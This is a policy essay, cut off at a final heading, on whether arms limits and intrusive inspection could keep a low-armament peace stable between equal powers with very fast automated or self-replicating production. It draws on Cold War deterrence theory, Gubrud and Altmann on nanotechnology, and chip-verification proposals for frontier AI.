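# Can arms control and intrusive verification stabilise a confrontation between equal high-technology powers?

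## What it means for a military confrontation to be stable

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit their weapons or how they use them, by treaty or tacit restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union practised it for much of the Cold War, and strategists built most of the theory around those two countries and their nuclear missiles. They took for granted that weapons are slow to build, which may not be true of powers with much faster factories.

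Suppose two states are equal in wealth and skill. Each keeps only a few weapons but owns automated factories that could produce thousands more within weeks. Neither government wants a war, and each knows that the other could begin a build-up at any time. Could agreed limits and inspections keep the peace? The physicist Mark Gubrud raised this question in 1997 about self-replicating production, in which machines can also make more of themselves, and he was doubtful. Others now ask it about military AI.

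A state's latent capacity is its ability to build weapons it has not yet built. Breakout is a sudden or secret move beyond agreed limits to gain a decisive advantage. In a low-armament peace, where rivals hold far fewer weapons than they could build, latent capacity is by definition large, so breakout is always a worry.

### What arms control is for

The most widely used definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Michael Krepon quotes in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). They held that the military relation between enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", and that both sides have an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of arming, and limiting the violence if war comes.

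Stability does not require trust, a treaty or fewer weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) considered it an open question whether enemies should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones. Ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass, and he saw two opposing retaliatory forces as a similar exchange. When he wrote, both superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement or right of inspection. He counted this as arms control because each side abstained in the expectation that the other would too.

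The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that arms control meant to make war less likely needs a theory of what causes war. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, used this remark to sort arms controllers by the theory they hold. People who blame the military-industrial complex and the culture around it want disarmament, meaning fewer weapons and an end to the organisations that produce them. People who blame weapons that reward whoever attacks first want stability, so they would restrict those weapons and permit the ones that help a defender. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning agreements that bind the dangerous state more tightly than the peaceful one.

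Each of these positions has a flawed record. The disarmament talks of the 1920s and 1930s did not prevent the Second World War, although disarmers reply that the talks never went far enough. Pursuing stability depends on classifying weapons as offensive or defensive, and governments do this to suit their own interests. At the Geneva disarmament conference of the 1930s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race*, Britain, France and the United States argued that aircraft carriers were essentially defensive, while Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union argued that they were inherently offensive. Britain and the United States did gain an advantage by getting Japan to accept six units of naval strength to their ten, but Japan later cheated. Advantage looks even harder to secure between equal powers, since neither has much reason to accept an inferior position.

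Maurer concludes that successful arms control agreements served several purposes at once. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences. But for two equals who both want to avoid war, stability is the purpose they can most plainly share.

### Crises and races

A confrontation has crisis stability when neither side gains much by striking or mobilising first. If two air forces keep all their bombers in the open on a few airfields, whichever takes off first can destroy the other on the ground. Both governments know this, so when tensions rise, a government that would much prefer peace may attack only because it expects to be attacked. Schelling called this problem "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

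Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, identified the two variables that mattered to the early arms controllers: how much better it is to strike first than second, and how likely war seems. As an invented example, suppose a state loses 60 in a war if it strikes first, 100 if the enemy does, and nothing if there is peace. Attacking then means a certain loss of 60, while waiting means an expected loss of 100 times the probability that the enemy attacks. A government that only wants to minimise its expected losses should attack once it puts that probability above 60%. If both sides' forces are protected so well that a state loses 95 even when it strikes first, the threshold rises to 95%.

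Jervis also noticed that the early theory omitted what a state expects from continued peace. If the state in the first example thinks it is falling behind and expects a loss of 20 from peace instead of zero, its threshold drops from 60% to 50%. An arms race can therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if the weapons are no better suited to a first strike than before.

Arms-race stability means that neither side gains much by building faster than the other. Schelling illustrated this with two rivals who each feel safe from sudden attack as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest number if each knows what the other has and is producing, but without that knowledge each has to build for the arsenal it fears the other might have. Schelling granted that no real weapons are this simple, but he thought the principle valid.

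Arms races usually start anyway because of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make its rival less safe. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, gave the standard example in a speech reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He argued that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviets would add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out, and both countries would end up where they began after spending a fortune.

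Ignorance makes the dilemma worse. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the "missile gap" of the 1960 presidential campaign came from two separate intelligence estimates, one from the Air Force and one from the Central Intelligence Agency. Someone leaked the Air Force's estimate, which gave the Soviets a substantial lead that did not exist, and it became a major campaign issue.

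A war can start because a state wants conquest, as well as because a security dilemma gets out of hand. Jervis contrasted 1914, which people often blame on threats and insecurity, with 1939, when British conciliation failed to stop Germany. A government needs to reassure a frightened rival but show strength to an aggressive one, and it may not know which it faces.

### Why the balance of terror seemed to hold

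A balance of terror is a peace that rests on each side's ability to destroy the other even after the other has struck first. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, attacked the belief, held by many people in the 1950s, that such a balance followed automatically once both sides had the bomb. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it, even if the ten were kept at separate places in very strong shelters.

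A country therefore deters attack with the force it would have left after the enemy's worst strike. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force: it must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

Within a decade, McNamara (1967) was claiming success in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech. He counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers underground, 41 Polaris submarines (most of them at sea and hidden at any moment) and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he said 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The alert force could therefore lose four-fifths of its weapons and still cause that much destruction.

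Large numbers of missiles also helped stability, contrary to ordinary intuition about disarmament. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, considered how a limit on missiles would affect the danger of surprise attack. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy can reduce them to 100 by firing 200, one at each. If it has 400, the enemy must fire two at each, or 800. If it has 800, the enemy must fire three at each, or 2,400. The attacker therefore needs only parity at the low level but a three-to-one lead at the high one, where cheating by a few dozen missiles would not be enough. A 1960s press report, *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, described McNamara as believing that the superpowers were at or near the point where even a surprise American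 attack would leave the Soviets with enough missiles to retaliate.

The slow pace of the arms race also helped stability. Missiles, silos and submarines took years to build, so each side could watch the other and adjust. An American intelligence estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, projected Soviet forces about six years ahead. Such forecasts could be wrong. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson reported that the Soviets were deploying hardened missiles faster than the previous year's estimate had predicted. But the Pentagon had planned for a "higher than expected" case, and the Soviets had not exceeded that. Even the American warhead stockpile, whose growth seems mad in retrospect, less than doubled in seven years, from about 18,000 in 1960 to 32,000 in 1967.

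Two lightly armed states with fast factories would have neither large arsenals to blunt the effect of cheating nor years of warning before a rival rearmed. They might still have well-hidden retaliatory forces, and much of the dispute is about whether those would be enough to keep the confrontation stable. Schelling argued as early as 1960 that cheating has larger consequences when there are few arms, so arms races might become more violent the lower the level from which they start.

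### The historians' objection

The Cold War was less orderly than this account suggests. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) argues that people who want to copy its "strategic stability", the umbrella term for these ideas, should examine it more closely. He observes that strategists never agreed on a definition. Schelling himself recommended something close to the opposite while he was writing about stability. In a 1961 memo on Berlin, which reached President Kennedy, he proposed that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to frighten the Soviet leadership rather than win the battle. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, saw the flaw in this: if three bombs bring six in reply, and six bring twelve, somebody will decide to stop signalling and launch a full first strike.

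American policy was no more consistent. The United States had promised to defend West Germany and other allies against larger conventional armies, partly so that they would not build their own nuclear bombs, but the promise was hard to believe once the United States had accepted its own vulnerability. President Nixon signed the 1972 agreements even though he wanted nuclear superiority. The United States then spent enormous sums on accurate missiles, such as the MX and the Trident D-5, whose use against Soviet forces was what stability theory warned against. Gavin also thinks the theory has little historical support. Pearl Harbor followed a long diplomatic collision that made war very likely, and most historians now see 1914 as the result of political decisions rather than mobilisation timetables.

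These are good reasons to distrust anyone who says that the superpowers designed a stable balance and then accepted it. They are weaker reasons to doubt that mutual deterrence works. Nixon could want superiority and still be unable to get it. The origins of earlier wars are also a limited guide to a confrontation with weapons that can cross the world in half an hour, because no earlier government had to make decisions under that pressure. In 1967 the scientist Paul Doty called mutual deterrence an unpleasant code to live by, but added that it had worked. The National Security Archive (2021) collection that includes his judgement also shows both superpowers seeking strategic advantage. Deterrence seems to have worked even while they did so.

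If two sides achieve what the theory recommends, neither can sensibly start a nuclear war, but each may therefore feel freer to start a smaller one. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Jervis thought people overstated the problem, since nobody can be sure a small war will stay small. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which convinced Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue.

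### Watching from outside and inspecting from inside

Any agreed limit needs a way to check compliance. Unilateral monitoring uses satellites, spies or intercepted signals and doesn't require the other side's cooperation. Intrusive verification places inspectors, sensors or auditors on the inspected state's territory, so that state has to cooperate. Schelling discussed reconnaissance satellites and also imagined each side having observation posts on the other's soil and inspectors close enough to reach a suspicious site within hours. New START, the American–Russian treaty of 2010, provided for both kinds.

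Gavin credits satellites with sharply reducing the danger of a massive attack without warning during the Cold War. They were good at finding large objects that took years to build, but a photograph of a factory roof reveals much less about what the machines underneath will be making next month. If the worry is latent capacity, inspectors probably have to go inside, where they will also see other things. Schelling had already noticed that the evidence that reassures a rival may also show him where to aim.

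Strategists have given four answers to the question of whether a confrontation between two equal powers can be stable. Some think that no armed peace between them would be stable. Others think that verified limits can hold, others that deterrence can keep the peace without inspectors, and others would feel safer with a lead over the rival or with strong defences. They disagree on five questions of fact and logic: how fast weapons production can grow, whether smaller arsenals need closer inspection, how much inspectors learn that would help an attacker, whether a state can respond to a breakout in time, and when arms races lead to war.

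## The argument that self-replicating production makes armed peace unstable

Gubrud (1997) argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that no armed peace between equals would last once machines could build almost anything, including copies of themselves.

He had in mind the molecular assembler, an idea of the engineer Eric Drexler. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, describes it as a program-controlled molecular machine that takes building blocks from its surroundings and moves them to the exact place where they will bond, somewhat as a living cell assembles proteins. With the right program, an assembler could copy itself, both could then do the same, and after enough generations they would all switch to making the final product. People in the field call this molecular manufacturing.

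Gubrud expected several countries to acquire self-replicating production at about the same time. Laboratories all over the world were already working on the preliminary steps, and he thought developing it early would cost so much that even the United States could gain a lead of only a few years. To make the lead permanent, it would have to use those years to impose its will on everyone else. He doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, so he expected a confrontation between rough equals.

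### Cheap weapons and idle factories

Gubrud thought that expense was the main thing keeping other countries out of an arms race with the United States in the 1990s. Assemblers would remove most of that expense, and most countries have enough raw material for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. A government that chose not to build a thousand times more weapons, when it could do so for almost nothing, would be restraining itself artificially. He thought such a large gap between possible and actual production was very unlikely to last. Some state would begin to build, cautiously at first, and others would notice and do the same.

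On this argument, a low-armament peace cannot last. Gubrud's evidence was the nuclear arms race, which people foresaw and failed to prevent. But his own nuclear figures partly count against him. The nuclear powers had made about 125,000 explosives since 1945, and he reckoned that the superpowers could have raised production several times over without intolerable strain. They had no reason to do so, and when he wrote, none of the five declared nuclear powers was building as fast as it could, and the two largest were cutting their arsenals. States can evidently leave a large capacity to build weapons unused for decades.

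Whether they do so probably depends on whether any number of weapons would be enough. A country that wants only to be able to destroy an attacker's cities can stop at some number, such as McNamara's 400 warheads. Weapons meant to destroy other weapons have no such limit, because the number needed depends on how many the enemy has. Gubrud's claim is much more convincing for weapons of this second kind.

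### What a head start is worth

Gubrud supposed that a mature assembler system might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. Within hours the machines would multiply until they ran short of materials or energy. They would then build more specialised machines, which would build the weapons, and the whole process might take a day. For each generation of copying it fell behind, a country would face roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. He thought that even a few-to-one imbalance might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so no government could safely wait once it suspected that a rival had begun.

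He gave no formula, but one follows from his assumptions. The calculations in the rest of this passage are not his. Suppose two countries begin with the same stock of machines, the stock doubles in a time T, and the second country starts a time D after the first. After a time t, the first country's stock has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) and the second's by 2^((t − D)/T). The force ratio is therefore 2^(D/T), which stays constant as long as both keep growing. The table gives this ratio for three doubling times. The middle one, 10,000 seconds, is about two hours and 47 minutes.

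| Head start (D) | T = 15 minutes | T = 10,000 seconds | T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1.06 | 1.00002 |
| 1 hour | 16 | 1.28 | 1.0001 |
| 1 day | 8 × 10²⁸ | 400 | 1.002 |
| 30 days | physically impossible | physically impossible | 1.06 |

A one-day head start therefore gives almost no advantage if factories double in a year, but an overwhelming one if they double in a few hours. How fast real factories can double is a separate empirical question.

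The multiplication factor for a one-day lead and a fifteen-minute doubling time is also physically impossible. One kilogram of assemblers multiplied by that factor would weigh about 13,000 times as much as the Earth. As Gubrud recognised, the matter and energy available to each country would limit growth long before then.

Suppose that the ceiling is the same for both countries, the doubling time is fifteen minutes and the head start is one hour. When the first country reaches the ceiling, the second has a sixteenth as much. The second catches up an hour later, so the first country's advantage at full strength lasts exactly as long as its head start. The first country was also ahead by sixteen to one on the way up, but with much smaller forces. The head start therefore matters only if the first country can win with those smaller forces or complete a decisive strike within an hour of reaching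 the ceiling.

A head start is therefore most dangerous when it is much longer than the doubling time and longer than an attack would take. If factories double in a year, a month's head start leaves enough time for an attack, but the 6% advantage it gives hardly justifies one. If they double in fifteen minutes but a decisive attack takes a week, the attacker needs its rival not to notice a week of rapid construction.

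Three things could make the advantage last longer. One country may simply have more territory and resources. A country that is ahead for an hour or a day could also use the time to seize materials in the oceans or in space, raising the limit on its own production. Finally, one side's machines may replicate faster. If one side's double every fifteen minutes and the other's every sixteen, and both start at the same moment, the faster side is ahead by almost six to one after ten hours. Gubrud thought the assumption of exactly matched technologies was unrealistic.

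A country with a temporary advantage is also under pressure to use it. Gubrud imagined a country that knows its technology is slightly inferior and therefore starts building early and in secret. Once its enemies find out, it may feel it has to attack before they catch up. A superpower with a large existing arsenal might also attack a rival whose factories are growing faster than its own. Theorists of preventive war study the same temptation in powers that expect to decline. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Altmann credits Gubrud with identifying "early-advantage instability" as a new type of instability, in addition to the familiar arms-race and first-strike types.

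### Two fleets in the same water

Once both countries have reached the same ceiling, neither has a numerical advantage. Gubrud thought that any peace they then settled into would also be unstable, at least wherever their forces occupied the same space.

The oceans are Gubrud's clearest example. During the Cold War, missile submarines were safe because they could hide. Gubrud expected cheap miniature sensors to fill the sea until nothing as large as a Trident submarine could hide there. He also expected both sides to fill it with small armed machines, which would mingle throughout the water, each close to an enemy.

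An attacker can send its machines an encrypted order in advance so that they all fire at the same instant. The defender may have programmed its machines to fire back automatically, but a warning cannot travel faster than light and takes time to process, so many of the machines would be destroyed before the warning reached them. As the build-up continues, the nearest enemy machines get closer and a strike takes less time. (In a fixed volume, a thousand times as many machines are about a tenth as far apart.) The advantage of firing first therefore grows with the size of the forces.

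This reverses Schelling's result that larger missile arsenals make a surprise attack harder. Schelling assumed that an attacker had to use up missiles to destroy missiles. In Gubrud's scenario, the machines sit next to each other and the attacker gains from timing.

He expected the problem to be worst in orbit, where weapons could strike at or near the speed of light, and milder along land borders, where missiles take time to reach their targets. Even there, a country could suffer enormous damage in the first minutes of a war.

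This part of the argument is harder to answer than the part about head starts because it doesn't require anyone to cheat or fall behind. But it applies only where forces mingle, and governments could agree to keep them apart. Besides continued nuclear disarmament, Gubrud thought the most important arms control step was a global treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He also wanted states to settle who owns what in space and at sea before the technology made those places worth fighting over.

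### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A country that lost its fleet of small machines in a few milliseconds could still threaten to destroy the attacker's cities. Gubrud therefore had to explain how this threat might stop deterring an attack, and he suggested several ways.

Assemblers could build machinery to dig deep, dispersed shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, and transport to evacuate cities in a few hours. Factories could make small interceptors in almost any number, enough to destroy much of a limited missile attack. Sabotage devices the size of tiny insects could enter the other side's territory and disable its weapons at a set time. If all of this worked, a government might think it could win a nuclear war.

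Altmann doubted the shelters and interceptors were plausible. He expressed no such doubt about tiny robots disarming missiles and bombers, or about swarms of sensors tracking submarines. Even so, he expected nuclear states to respond by adding warheads and dispersing them.

Gubrud admitted that his "Strangelovian scenarios" all assume a large advantage on one side while the other stands still. He did not find such an advantage plausible, but he thought it plausible that each side would fear the other gaining one, and he considered this fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

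A worried nuclear power could also build more bombs. Gubrud estimated that, with conventional technology alone, a country such as China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade, and the United States could produce hundreds of thousands. He found it easy to imagine assemblers producing millions. Some might be radiological weapons designed to poison whole regions, since nanomachines may be especially vulnerable to radiation. The result would be a new balance of terror, far more frightening than the old one and, in his view, perhaps still unstable.

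### Full automation without nanotechnology

Gubrud also thought that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to essentially the same dilemmas even if molecular manufacturing turned out to be impossible. By such intelligence he meant systems that can replace human brains in almost any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle. They need not be conscious or resemble people.

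He reasoned that people, rather than materials, limit how much a country can produce and how fast it can arm. Even highly motivated workers get tired, make mistakes and go home, and they may refuse to take part in a senseless war. If machines do all the work, a government can order the whole apparatus into action "without delay or resistance". A production system that needs no people can by definition build another one like itself, so it too can grow exponentially.

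However, Gubrud conceded that ordinary bulk manufacturing would probably replicate much more slowly than assemblers, which weakens the claim that the dilemmas would be the same. If automated factories took a year to double, a month's head start would give an advantage of only 6%, and a day's delay would be little reason to panic. Automation alone would not put a side that lost a few minutes at a two-to-one disadvantage, as nanotechnology would. A slower race could still be dangerous, because machines might design new weapons faster than a rival could understand them, and because a government would no longer need the consent of the people who used to build its weapons and fight.

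Gubrud thought the worst case was for assemblers to arrive at the same time as advanced AI, or after the software for it already existed. If assemblers came first, he thought, the world would have more time to understand what self-replicating capital implies. If they came late, the step from breakthrough to full deployment might be too quick to control.

### Treder and Phoenix on trade and secrecy

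Mike Treder, co-founder of the think tank Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, took up the argument some years later in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005). He credited mutual assured destruction and countries' dependence on each other's trade with preventing a third world war, and he expected molecular manufacturing to weaken both.

Gubrud's paper had already argued that if every country can make what it needs from local materials and sunlight, without relying on trade, each loses an economic reason to stay on good terms with its neighbours. Gubrud added that the seabed, Antarctica and space would become worth exploiting at the same time, so common interests would decline while new disputes appeared. He thought even democracies and old allies might quarrel over these territories.

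Treder put more weight on secrecy. Nuclear weapons take a large industrial effort, which outsiders can track. A nanotechnology programme would be harder to see. Designers could test prototypes quickly and cheaply, and once they had settled on a design, a country might produce vast numbers of weapons overnight. A government would find it nearly impossible to know how much its enemy could soon produce. Treder granted that this uncertainty could make governments cautious, but he thought it could also tempt them to strike first. He also expected many more countries to have this technology than have nuclear weapons.

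He rejected a ban on the technology, which he considered unworkable and a waste of immense benefits, and he also rejected waiting to see what happens. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix list a fast arms race leading to global war among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, and conclude that some form of international regulation may be necessary. They add that nobody knows how long the technology will take to spread exponentially. An article on the website Nanotechnology Now urged the United States to lead work on such rules before the technology arrives, partly because the rules would be so hard to establish.

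This adds little evidence that the race would be as fast as Gubrud feared, but Treder shows that a hidden capacity can be frightening even before anyone has used it.

### Altmann's more cautious version

Altmann examined the physical assumptions more closely than Treder did. He thought a build-up within hours or days would be implausible when the technology first appeared, because engineers would still be learning how to use it, but conceivable once it was in wide use. Even then, a factory making weapons from steel, aluminium or titanium would have to be supplied with metal and energy. Products made from light elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon could use material from air, soil and plants almost anywhere, which would favour small weapons. But small weapons carry little explosive and have limited speed and range. Destroying a ship or a bunker would still take tens or hundreds of kilograms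 of explosive, or heavy projectiles, so large weapons would not disappear.

These limits make Gubrud's one-day build-up look like an extreme case, but they don't make the confrontation stable. Altmann added that a government might fear the enemy had already planted tiny devices inside its important installations, ready to strike at any moment, and might plant its own in return. If the devices could multiply outdoors, finding one could justify a drastic response, and a false alarm could have the same effect. He also thought mistrust might spread to allies, since a partner with a small lead could become very powerful very quickly.

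Altmann saw no sign that defence would have an advantage over offence. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines, but Altmann thought it unclear why these would beat offensive ones.

### Banning weapons before anyone has them

Altmann's remedy was preventive arms control, which means limiting a weapon before any state has acquired it, usually from the development stage. States therefore do not have to give up a weapon they already have.

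In 2005 Altmann proposed detailed limits in seven areas of more ordinary nanotechnology. He would ban self-contained sensors smaller than a few centimetres, small arms and ammunition without metal, and (with very few exceptions) mobile devices smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 metres. He would also ban uncrewed armed vehicles, or at least require a human decision before any weapon fires. His other three proposals were a ten-year moratorium on non-medical changes to the human body, a general ban on space weapons, and stronger conventions against chemical and biological weapons.

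The size limits suit inspectors, although they look crude. Someone walking through a barracks can see whether a machine is shorter than a hand, sometimes with a magnifying instrument, without understanding its software. The rules also work better as bans than as quotas, because finding a single device proves a violation of a total ban, while checking a quota means finding and counting every device. In the lecture *Revolutionary Technologies and International Security*, Altmann (2013) considered allowing the United States, Russia and China 150,000 armed microrobots each, and concluded that inspectors would find the number extremely difficult to check even if they could go anywhere.

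A limit can be worthwhile even if verification is imperfect. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote molecular nanotechnology, argued in 2000 that a ban which was 99.99% effective would merely hand the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Altmann replied that no arms treaty could meet this standard. The sensible comparison is between the danger from undetected cheating and the danger from having no limits.

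He had no comparable design for molecular manufacturing itself, since nobody knew enough about the technology. He wrote that unlimited production at little cost would contradict the idea of limiting weapons by number. Any limits would have to come early, cover civilian as well as military uses, and leave almost no loopholes. Inspectors would need powers like those a state uses to enforce the law at home, and their inspections would expose so many military secrets that governments might see the inspections themselves as a threat.

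By 2013, Altmann thought it improbable that armed forces preparing for victory would accept inspections anywhere at any time, even for technologies much nearer-term than assemblers. If they refused, he thought states could either keep the existing international system and accept unregulated arms races, or give a democratised United Nations a monopoly of legitimate force, as governments have within their own borders.

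### Objections and concessions

An obvious objection to the argument is that the machines may never exist. Altmann cites two sceptical articles from 2001. In one, the chemist Richard Smalley called self-replicating mechanical nanobots "simply not possible in our world". In the other, George Whitesides expected self-replicating systems to resemble biology and saw no sign of other kinds. Drexler and his colleagues published rebuttals to both, and Altmann knew of no refereed paper that criticised the basic concept. He thought it should be taken seriously as possible in principle. But in 2013 he put self-replicating nanorobots under "utopian scenarios" and considered them too speculative for the moment.

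Gubrud conceded in 1997 that nobody was close to building an assembler. His argument is therefore about what might happen if production became extremely fast. The idea that the force ratio depends on delay and doubling time applies to any technology. The technical doubts mainly cast doubt on his fifteen-minute figure, and so on the most alarming numbers.

The objection from nuclear deterrence is more serious, because it would hold even if the machines existed. Gubrud first wrote that a confrontation could be unstable if no balance of terror was holding the two sides back. He later conceded that large numbers of nuclear weapons "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent" to any adventure likely to bring on their use. He still worried that commanders might lose their nerve as forces massed around them, or might think that they could confine a war to the oceans and space. This is a reasonable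 fear, and it is the stability–instability paradox in a new setting. But his argument supports only the claim that a confrontation could be unstable, not his conclusion that deterrence would become obsolete and a stable armed peace would be impossible.

He also conceded that inspectors could verify a promise not to produce weapons in mass, or to prepare the facilities for doing so. He thought the sheer mass of weapons would be the most threatening feature of a build-up. States could voluntarily let their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory.

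Such monitoring could help even if it could not stop a build-up, because the other side would respond sooner. With a doubling time of 10,000 seconds, a country that starts a day late is outnumbered 400 to one. If inspectors raise the alarm and it starts fifteen minutes late, the ratio is 1.06 to one. Both countries would then end up heavily armed, but neither would have gained much by starting first.

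Gubrud doubted whether such an arrangement would survive a crisis, because he expected the mere threat of violence to lead states to withdraw from a weak agreement. Inspections would be much easier to set up in peacetime than during an arms race, but arms control has no natural constituency apart from public fear of war, and in peacetime the public is not afraid. He wanted the nuclear powers to finish disarming, with intrusive verification, although he had just argued that their weapons might stabilise a confrontation. If they did disarm, much more would depend on the inspections he considered fragile.

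His final remedy was an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". Countries would keep their own laws and customs but give up the independent right to defend themselves by force. He did not want a world government that could become a tyranny. He said little about who would command the remaining forces or what would happen if a large member left.

Airminded's *The nanobot will always get through* (2007), an essay on a history blog, compares Altmann's call for an international monopoly of force with similar appeals in the ages of the bomber and the atomic bomb. An international air force had some support in the early 1930s, notably from France, but nobody created one. The world has so far survived without such a force, though the essay acknowledges that this does not prove the warnings behind these appeals will always be wrong.

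More seriously, Gubrud's remedy requires more trust than the treaties he expected to collapse. States that would abandon an inspection agreement at the first serious threat are unlikely to hand over their armies. If they did trust each other that much, a verified limit on weapons might be enough.

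## The argument that verified limits can keep the peace

Gubrud conceded that inspectors could verify a promise not to mass-produce weapons, but doubted the arrangement would survive a crisis. More hopeful writers assume that rivals distrust each other and will cheat when it pays, but argue that limits can hold if each side would notice cheating soon enough to respond.

The argument relies on the fact that a rapid build-up takes large physical things. A factory that makes millions of weapons needs buildings, power lines, machine tools and raw materials, even if each weapon is the size of an insect and its design is a computer file. Similarly, training a leading AI model (adjusting it on huge amounts of data until it performs well) takes many thousands of specialised chips, even though the finished model is a file that a spy could carry out on a drive. Most of these chips sit in data centres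 that *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, compares to small cities using the output of entire power plants. Inspectors might therefore be able to count the chips, although they could never find every copy of a model.

Chips suit this approach because so few companies can make them. According to the UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Unlike Gubrud's assemblers, chips also cannot copy themselves. If inspectors watch the chip factories, a state that has hidden some chips cannot easily add to them, so its head start does not grow exponentially as it would with assemblers.

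The most detailed proposals of this kind are about AI, not weapons factories. They are still relevant to Gubrud's problem because he expected advanced AI to create much the same dilemmas as assemblers. A state planning a very fast build-up would also want AI to design the weapons and run the factories.

Mauricio Baker, a policy researcher, compared possible AI treaties with nuclear ones in 2023. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation would be demanding, since engineers would need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up a partial inspection system early so that they could complete it quickly once they had the political will. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) notes that Baker also stressed quick detection and rules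 that governments can update as the technology changes.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team published Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The story runs to 2040. In it, the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments behave naturally, which includes trying to cheat. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander wrote some of the text, though the team does not list him as an author.

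At the start of the story, companies are on course to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in 2030. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race for it. They let AI improve under a shared limit until 2035, pause at about the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

Each side first declares its chips. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers. To find existing chips, the governments look for large data centres and trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. The team estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

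The owners then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. Other auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go to the same sites. Both governments raise the limit on what AI may do at the same time and by the same amount.

A cheating country would therefore have 1.5% of its chips in secret against 98.5% working in the open, a disadvantage of 66 to one. Alexander reports the team's estimate that the hidden chips would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. The plan depends on both numbers, which are the team's own. If inspectors found only 90% of the chips, the disadvantage would fall to nine to one.

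Plan A's last resort is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country puts data centres where the other could destroy them, such as Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Either country could then wreck the other's AI industry, but would lose its own.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that exposed data centres, unlike some missile forces, cannot survive an attack. During a false alarm, a government might destroy or seize its rival's data centres for fear of losing its own. I think he is right about false alarms, but a government that strikes first does not protect itself, because its rival can still destroy its data centres in return. So the arrangement is closer to Schelling's exchange of hostages than to bombers parked in the open.

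The AI chips held hostage may not be equally valuable to both sides, though. The critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines that China depends less on them than the United States does, and so might gain by destroying everyone's. The review also points out that no instrument can detect when a rival's AI research has become dangerous, the way radar can detect incoming missiles, so governments would have to rely on experts who are notorious for disagreeing.

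The same review criticises Plan A for having no procedure to settle disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives in. A co-author of the plan replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that open research with a mutual threat is still better than the present situation. That may be true, but states are more likely to sign an agreement if they know how disagreements will be settled. The SALT treaties of the 1970s, which limited American and Soviet missiles, came with a permanent commission for this purpose.

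It is also unclear why both governments would sign. Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the AI race. The review puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but lists batteries, robots, power plants and many other things in which China leads. It doubts that a confident power would accept such invasive inspections to avoid a defeat it does not expect. The plan's author agreed that this would weaken China's motive to sign, but said it would strengthen America's. Two equal powers would have much reason to make a deal only if each feared losing, and each might instead expect to win.

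### The MIRI draft

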